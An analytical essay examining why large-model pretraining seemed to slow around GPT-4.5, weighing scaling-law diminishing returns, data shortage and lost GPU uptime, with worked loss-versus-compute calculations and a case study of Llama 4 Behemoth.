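"Diminishing returns" can mean that gains are as small as a scaling law predicts, that they are smaller than it predicts, or that good data is running out. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier models, that relates test loss to the resources used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found roughly this relation between test loss L and training computing C, where C₀ is a constant:

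L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Using ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining. Based on that figure, a run with ten times the compute would cost about $2 billion at the same prices.

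McGrew says that diminishing returns of this kind are "baked in". They applied to GPT-3 and GPT-4 as well, so they can't be the whole reason progress slowed in 2024, but they can lead a developer to decide that the next step isn't worth its price.

A failure of the scaling law would be something new. A model would get the planned compute and plenty of good data, but its test loss would still be clearly higher than the formula predicted. People who say that pretraining has "hit a wall" often mean this kind of failure.

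A data shortage is a separate problem, because the formula assumes that developers can supply more text as they add computing. In its analysis of hardware failures, Epoch AI uses a common rule that amounts to 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of computing. Chow and Gross-Whitaker estimate that GPT-4's pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and GPT-4.5's ten times as many. The ideal amount of text would then be about 9 trillion tokens for GPT-4, 29 trillion for GPT-4.5 and 91 trillion for a model trained with ten times the computing of GPT-4.5.

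Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens and the much smaller Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, according to Costello's *The Yield Rate of Large Training Clusters* (2025). There may have been just about enough text for GPT-4.5 but far too little for a successor. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reports that models already used nearly all the data on the public internet.

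On a graph of test loss against computing, these possibilities would look different:

| What happened | Where the finished model's test loss would be |
|---|---|
| Friction cost computing | On the predicted curve, at less computing than planned |
| Friction cost calendar time | On the curve at the planned computing, but late |
| Friction cost model quality | Above the curve |
| Gains were as small as the law predicts | On the curve at the planned computing, on time |
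| The scaling law failed | Above the curve |
| Good data ran short | Above the curve, probably by more in larger models |

A loss higher than predicted could come from a hidden bug, poor data or a scaling law that no longer holds, and the developer would have to fix the bug or change the data to find out which. Outsiders can't compare GPT-4.5's loss with a prediction because OpenAI hasn't published the model's test loss and, Axios reports, declined to give details of its size or compute.

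### What lost computing does to a tenfold increase

Suppose that a developer plans a run with ten times the computing of its last one and ends it on the planned date. If f is the effective training time, the new run keeps 10 × f times as much computing as the old one. Scaling laws work in multiples, so the fair measure of progress is logarithmic:

share of the tenfold step = log₁₀(10 × f) = 1 + log₁₀ f

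The last column of the table uses the exponent of 0.05.

| Effective training time | Increase in useful computing | Share of the step | Fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10-fold | 100% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 9-fold | 95% | 10.4% |
| 80% | 8-fold | 90% | 9.9% |
| 44% | 4.4-fold | 64% | 7.1% |

Llama 3's training run had an effective training time of over 90%. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues calculated an effective training time of 80% with partial recovery and 44% without it. At 44%, the developer wastes more than half of the cluster's time but still gets about two-thirds of the expected improvement. Effective training time would have to fall to 32% to lose half of that improvement, and to 13% to lose nine-tenths of it.

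The example assumes that the earlier run lost no time. If that run had lost 10% of its time, an effective training time of 80% in the later run would give an 8.9-fold increase rather than an eightfold one, because a comparison between generations depends only on how much the share of time lost changed. The example also assumes that there is enough good text and that the developer chose a model of the right size for the computing it ended up with.

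The exponent is the least certain part, because Kaplan and colleagues measured it on much smaller models. Later scaling laws also add a minimum loss that no amount of computing can remove, which makes the percentages in the last column smaller. The share of the improvement that a run gets is more reliable. With an exponent three times as large, a run at 44% would get 68% of the improvement instead of 66%, and a minimum loss wouldn't change these shares, since it is the same before and after.

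A few percent of test loss may matter a great deal to users. In OpenAI's video on GPT-4.5, a speaker attributes the model's common sense and grasp of nuance to a small improvement in test loss. Still, the example limits how much lost uptime can explain. By this formula, a tenfold increase would lower the loss by only about a tenth, and Meta's worst case would remove about a third of that reduction.

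### How much the largest runs lost

The argument that friction caused the slow progress needs three premises:

1. The largest training runs lost a great deal to faults, bugs and coordination.
2. The losses affected models that developers released or meant to release.
3. Without the losses, those models would have come notably sooner or been notably better.

Meta's 44% figure suggests the largest losses, but it is a calculation, and Meta's measured results on up to 32,000 GPUs were over 90%. The slow start of GPT-4.5's training is better evidence of large losses, because an estimated finish two years away suggests that training was running at a fraction of its planned speed.

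Costello, who writes for the AI company Ceramic, estimates that released models account for about 3% of the GPU time Meta's clusters could have supplied, 5% for OpenAI, 5.5% for Anthropic and 10% for xAI. He guesses that unavailable machines, idle machines, badly conceived runs and failed runs each take up about a fifth of the total, and he blames most of the loss on poor management.

These percentages are too rough to support the argument. Costello infers the size of several models from how fast they answer, and his Meta figure rises from 3% to over 10% if he counts 100,000 GPUs instead of 350,000. Much of the remaining time also goes to research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that the company uses more computing power for exploration than for training its final models.

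More importantly, a low yield can explain a slowdown only if the yield used to be higher, but Costello estimates that Meta's was about 3% in both 2024 and 2025.

Chen also responded to reports that OpenAI had to stop and restart GPT-4.5's training a couple of times in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead* (Kantrowitz, 2025). He said OpenAI often stops runs to analyze them and then restarts them, and that it did so with GPT-4 and its reasoning models too. This makes the restarts sound routine, but he neither confirmed nor denied that OpenAI abandoned a full attempt. GPT-4.5 probably lost a lot of time early on, but there is much less evidence that the largest runs lost a lot of uptime throughout.

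### Which models the losses affected

Most of the leading models of the period didn't come from very large pretraining runs. Epoch AI finds that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Failures in 100,000-GPU runs can't have damaged models that weren't trained in such runs. GPT-5's performance is also poor evidence about larger pretraining runs, because Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

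However, friction may have slowed progress by keeping larger models from appearing. If GPT-4.5 had been ready in mid-2024, OpenAI could have built its reasoning models on it, and Chow and Gross-Whitaker cite evidence that reinforcement learning works better on models with more pretraining. But reinforcement learning requires a model to produce many answers during training, which takes more time and computing when the model is large. Epoch AI gives this as a reason OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5, and the same reason might have applied a year earlier.

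GPT-4.5 is the one released OpenAI model that engineering friction clearly affected. Its training took an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 7.2 million GPU-days if OpenAI used H100s at the per-GPU speed of Llama 3's training. That could mean 34,000 GPUs for seven months with no lost time, or 100,000 GPUs for five and a half months at 44% effective training time. Both fit what is known of the schedule.

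Chen mentions efficiency improvements as well as computing when he describes a step of this size. Computing may therefore have increased less than tenfold, which would make the job smaller than these figures suggest.

### Late models and worse models

The main objection to the third premise is that a team can extend its run. A run that would take three months with no lost time takes 3.3 months at 90% effective training time, 3.75 months at 80% and 6.8 months at 44%. The final model is the same in each case. The delay at 80% is about three weeks, which is hardly noticeable in a gap of nearly two years between models, and even at 44% the delay is less than four months.

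Extending a run, though, keeps the cluster from doing other work while rival models improve. Chow and Gross-Whitaker mainly attribute the disappointment with GPT-4.5 to the many models released between it and GPT-4, which hid the gains from pretraining. A delay can therefore make a model look worse even if its quality hasn't changed. If GPT-4.5 had appeared in mid-2024, when Microsoft reportedly expected it, people would have compared it with GPT-4o instead of o1 and o3-mini.

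A data shortage would weaken the friction argument further, because the scarcer the data, the less a model's quality depends on uptime. If a developer has already used its best text, more computing goes to repeated or poorer text, so losing some of that computing does less harm and extending the run brings less benefit.

Engineering friction could have reduced model quality directly, through hidden faults or uneven batches. The small experiments on both suggest that they do little lasting harm in most cases. Judging whether GPT-4.5 was an exception requires its test loss.

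### GPT-4.5's predicted loss and its data

OpenAI's staff say that GPT-4.5 performed as well as they had projected. Kantrowitz asked Chen whether adding similar amounts of computing and data still brought the same returns, and Chen replied, "we are seeing the same returns". He said that OpenAI projects a new model's performance from all its earlier ones and that GPT-4.5 landed at the next order of magnitude. In OpenAI's video, a speaker describes predictable test loss as a defining feature of the GPT models. Deciphr AI's notes also include the remark that scaling laws will "probably keep going for a long time".

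If this is right, it counts against both a failed scaling law and serious damage from hidden faults, because either would have put the loss above the curve. Predictable loss is still consistent with delays and with small gains, which the law itself predicts. The speakers were also promoting their own model and gave no numbers.

In an outside check, Chow and Gross-Whitaker relate training compute to benchmark scores across Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released all eight within eight months, so better methods should explain little of the difference in their scores. When they extend the trend to GPT-4.5's estimated training compute, the model scores at or above the predicted level.

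The check is useful but indirect. It uses benchmark scores instead of test loss, and it extends the trend to more than six times the compute of the largest Llama model. The scores also reflect post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or to reason, and OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as an advance in both stages. A reader commenting on the essay makes the same criticism, that it's hard to judge pretraining without access to the underlying models.

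Chow and Gross-Whitaker get similar results with a second method, which starts from GPT-4's scores and assumes that better techniques make computing four times as effective each year. Over two years, that turns a tenfold increase in computing into an effective 160-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, the extra computing then accounts for only 45% of the expected improvement. The rest comes from better techniques, many of which OpenAI could also use in smaller, cheaper models such as GPT-4o. This helps explain how GPT-4.5 could be on trend and still seem only slightly better than the model people were already using. Chen told Kantrowitz that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday use and nearly 70% for professional work.

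The team's comments on data are more pessimistic. Deciphr AI quotes a speaker as saying, "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce." In the video, the speaker limits this to "some aspects of the data", so the data shortage evidently affected only part of the work. Another speaker says there is "a ceiling to how deep of an insight" a GPT model can gain from its data.

These comments are compatible with predictable loss. OpenAI may have had enough good text for GPT-4.5 overall but expected a shortage at the next step, as the 20-token rule would suggest. Or its projections may already have allowed for weaker data, in which case meeting them proves less. The speakers propose finding many small improvements in how much a model learns from each token, "10% here, 20% there". Ten improvements of 15% each would compound to a fourfold gain, somewhat more than the 3.2-fold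 increase in text that a tenfold increase in computing requires.

A more ambitious version of the friction argument holds that OpenAI meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5 but achieved only a tenfold increase in computing instead of the 100-fold increase that a full version number implies. The loss would be half of the planned step on a logarithmic scale, far more than in the 44% example. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. But a 100-fold increase would have taken 100,000 H100s about two years at Llama 3's speed, even without interruptions. OpenAI can't realistically have planned to finish that by mid-2024, so most of the shortfall in this version would come from a lack of GPUs.

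### The case that larger pretraining had stopped paying

Some commentators saw GPT-4.5 as the end of scaling laws. Axios wrote that pretraining "may have hit a wall" and that its costs, data needs and diminishing returns were pushing the industry toward other methods. Fortune reports that OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" in its technical paper, then deleted the line within hours. The best evidence for this view is that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, did worse on many tasks than reasoning models that cost much less to run.

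That evidence is about value for money and doesn't show that the law failed. In remarks quoted by Axios, McGrew concludes that pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025" because o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems, but he adds that it "isn't dead". Not every customer saw diminishing returns. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that GPT-4.5 was about 20% better at tasks such as extracting information from very large datasets. Later large models, beginning with Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, made big gains that their developers credited partly to better pretraining.

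Epoch AI attributes the slowdown in pretraining to better returns on post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. With Epoch AI's illustrative budget of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, tripling pretraining would add $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling post-training. A developer would rationally choose to triple post-training even if its clusters never failed and the scaling law held exactly.

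The numbers are only illustrative, and Epoch AI warns that the savings differ between benchmarks. It also expects the advantage to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training computing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining computing would match pretraining after eight months, and scaling it further would then take as much computing as scaling pretraining.

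A shortage of computing pushed developers in the same direction. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who says companies have to divide their computing among pretraining, post-training and serving users. They couldn't scale up pretraining and still do enough of the rest. According to Transformer, they also lacked enough computing in one location to do a big enough run efficiently. This shortage can create engineering friction. OpenAI responded to it by training GPT-4.5 across several clusters, which required extra coordination.

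### The case that better engineering would have helped

Chen makes the strongest argument for the opposite view. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he says that people have declared pretraining finished many times, and that better engineering or a new research idea has always removed the bottleneck. He also says that scaling laws have held over "almost 10 orders of magnitude". Even if the law holds over that whole range, the formula with the 0.05 exponent implies that each tenfold increase in computing lowers test loss by only 11%, and a ten-billion-fold increase lowers it by about two-thirds.

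OpenAI's experience offers some support for the engineering explanation. Chen said in late 2025 that the company had spent the previous six months strengthening its pretraining team and could now compete with Gemini 3 on pretraining. If pretraining had reached a fixed limit, more people and attention would have achieved little. He also said that a large model depends on many small improvements in the speed and numerical accuracy of its code, and that a team can't use as many GPUs as OpenAI does now without them.

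But this doesn't mean faults and bugs had been holding pretraining back. Chen told Kantrowitz that one reason for the long gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's focus on reasoning models, which was a reasonable choice given the returns Epoch AI describes. Chen also leads OpenAI's research, so he has an interest in presenting every limit as one his staff can overcome.

### Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs

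Costello puts the training of Behemoth, the largest model in Meta's Llama 4 family, on 32,000 GPUs, so it is not a clear example of engineering friction at 100,000. Costello also quotes Mark Zuckerberg as telling investors that Meta was training Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, but one job need not use a whole cluster.

Salpekar and colleagues report an effective training time of 95% to 97% for a recurring job of about that size. They don't name the model, which had 2 trillion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design. Behemoth also activates only some of its parameters for each token (290 billion, by Costello's count), so the job may well have been Behemoth's.

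Costello estimates that Behemoth's pretraining took 62 days, assuming it used the same 40 trillion tokens as Llama 4 Scout. If Behemoth ran as reliably as the job in Meta's paper, it lost two or three days to interruptions. A delay that short can't explain why Meta still hadn't released the model in July 2025, when Costello wrote. The hidden faults in the 32,000-GPU job could have lowered the final model's quality, but nobody has reported that they did.

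Diminishing returns are a more plausible part of the explanation. On Costello's assumptions, Behemoth used about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, only 1.8 times as many as Llama 3 405B. With the 0.05 exponent, that increase would lower test loss by 3%. Any larger improvement had to come from better data or methods. Epoch AI notes that Behemoth didn't clearly outperform the best models from competing companies, some of which used less compute. This suggests that Meta's data or methods were weaker, which is neither a failure of the cluster nor evidence of a general limit to scaling.

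Meta could also have finished sooner on more GPUs, even with heavy losses of training time. At the same speed per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have done Behemoth's 62 days of work in about 20 days without interruptions, or 46 days at 44% effective training time. The larger job would have used more than twice as many GPU-hours but finished more than two weeks earlier.
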